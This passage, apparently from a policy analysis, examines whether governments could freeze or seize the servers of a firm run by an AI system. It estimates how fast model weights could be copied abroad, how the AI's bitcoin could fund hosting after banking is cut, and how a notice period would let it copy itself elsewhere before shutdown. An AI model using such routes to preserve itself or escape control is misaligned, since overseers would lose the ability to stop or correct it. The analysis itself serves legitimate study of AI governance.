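The software is far easier to move than the company or its machines. A model whose weights take up one terabyte could cross a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. It would need suitable chips at the other end, which the firm would have to rent or buy from someone a government might be able to reach.

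### The servers when there is no offence

Suppose the example firm has an American member and has broken no law, and the United States wants the country hosting the firm's $5m of servers to freeze them. The Justice Department could not write the request, because it would have no offence to describe. The dual criminality requirement would not be met, because the firm's conduct would not be a crime in either country. The faster channels would not help either, since they all require a suspected crime.

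The president might still block the hosting contract, since the operator is foreign. The firm's American bank would then stop paying the operator, but the AI system would still have $4m in bitcoin. If the servers cost $300,000 each, the firm has about 16 of them. If each draws ten kilowatts and hosting costs $200 per kilowatt a month, the bill would be about $32,000 a month. The bitcoin would cover that for ten years, longer than the machines would be worth running.

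The host country could act under its own law if it had its own grounds, such as a threat to its security. It could also force the American owner to sell it the servers. If it took them without paying, the owner might be able to claim compensation under an investment treaty.

The operator could end the dispute sooner by cancelling the contract, and an operator with many American customers might do so as soon as officials asked. The firm would still own the machines and could ship them to another building. If the operator gave a month's notice, the AI system would also have time to copy its software elsewhere before anyone unplugged the machines.
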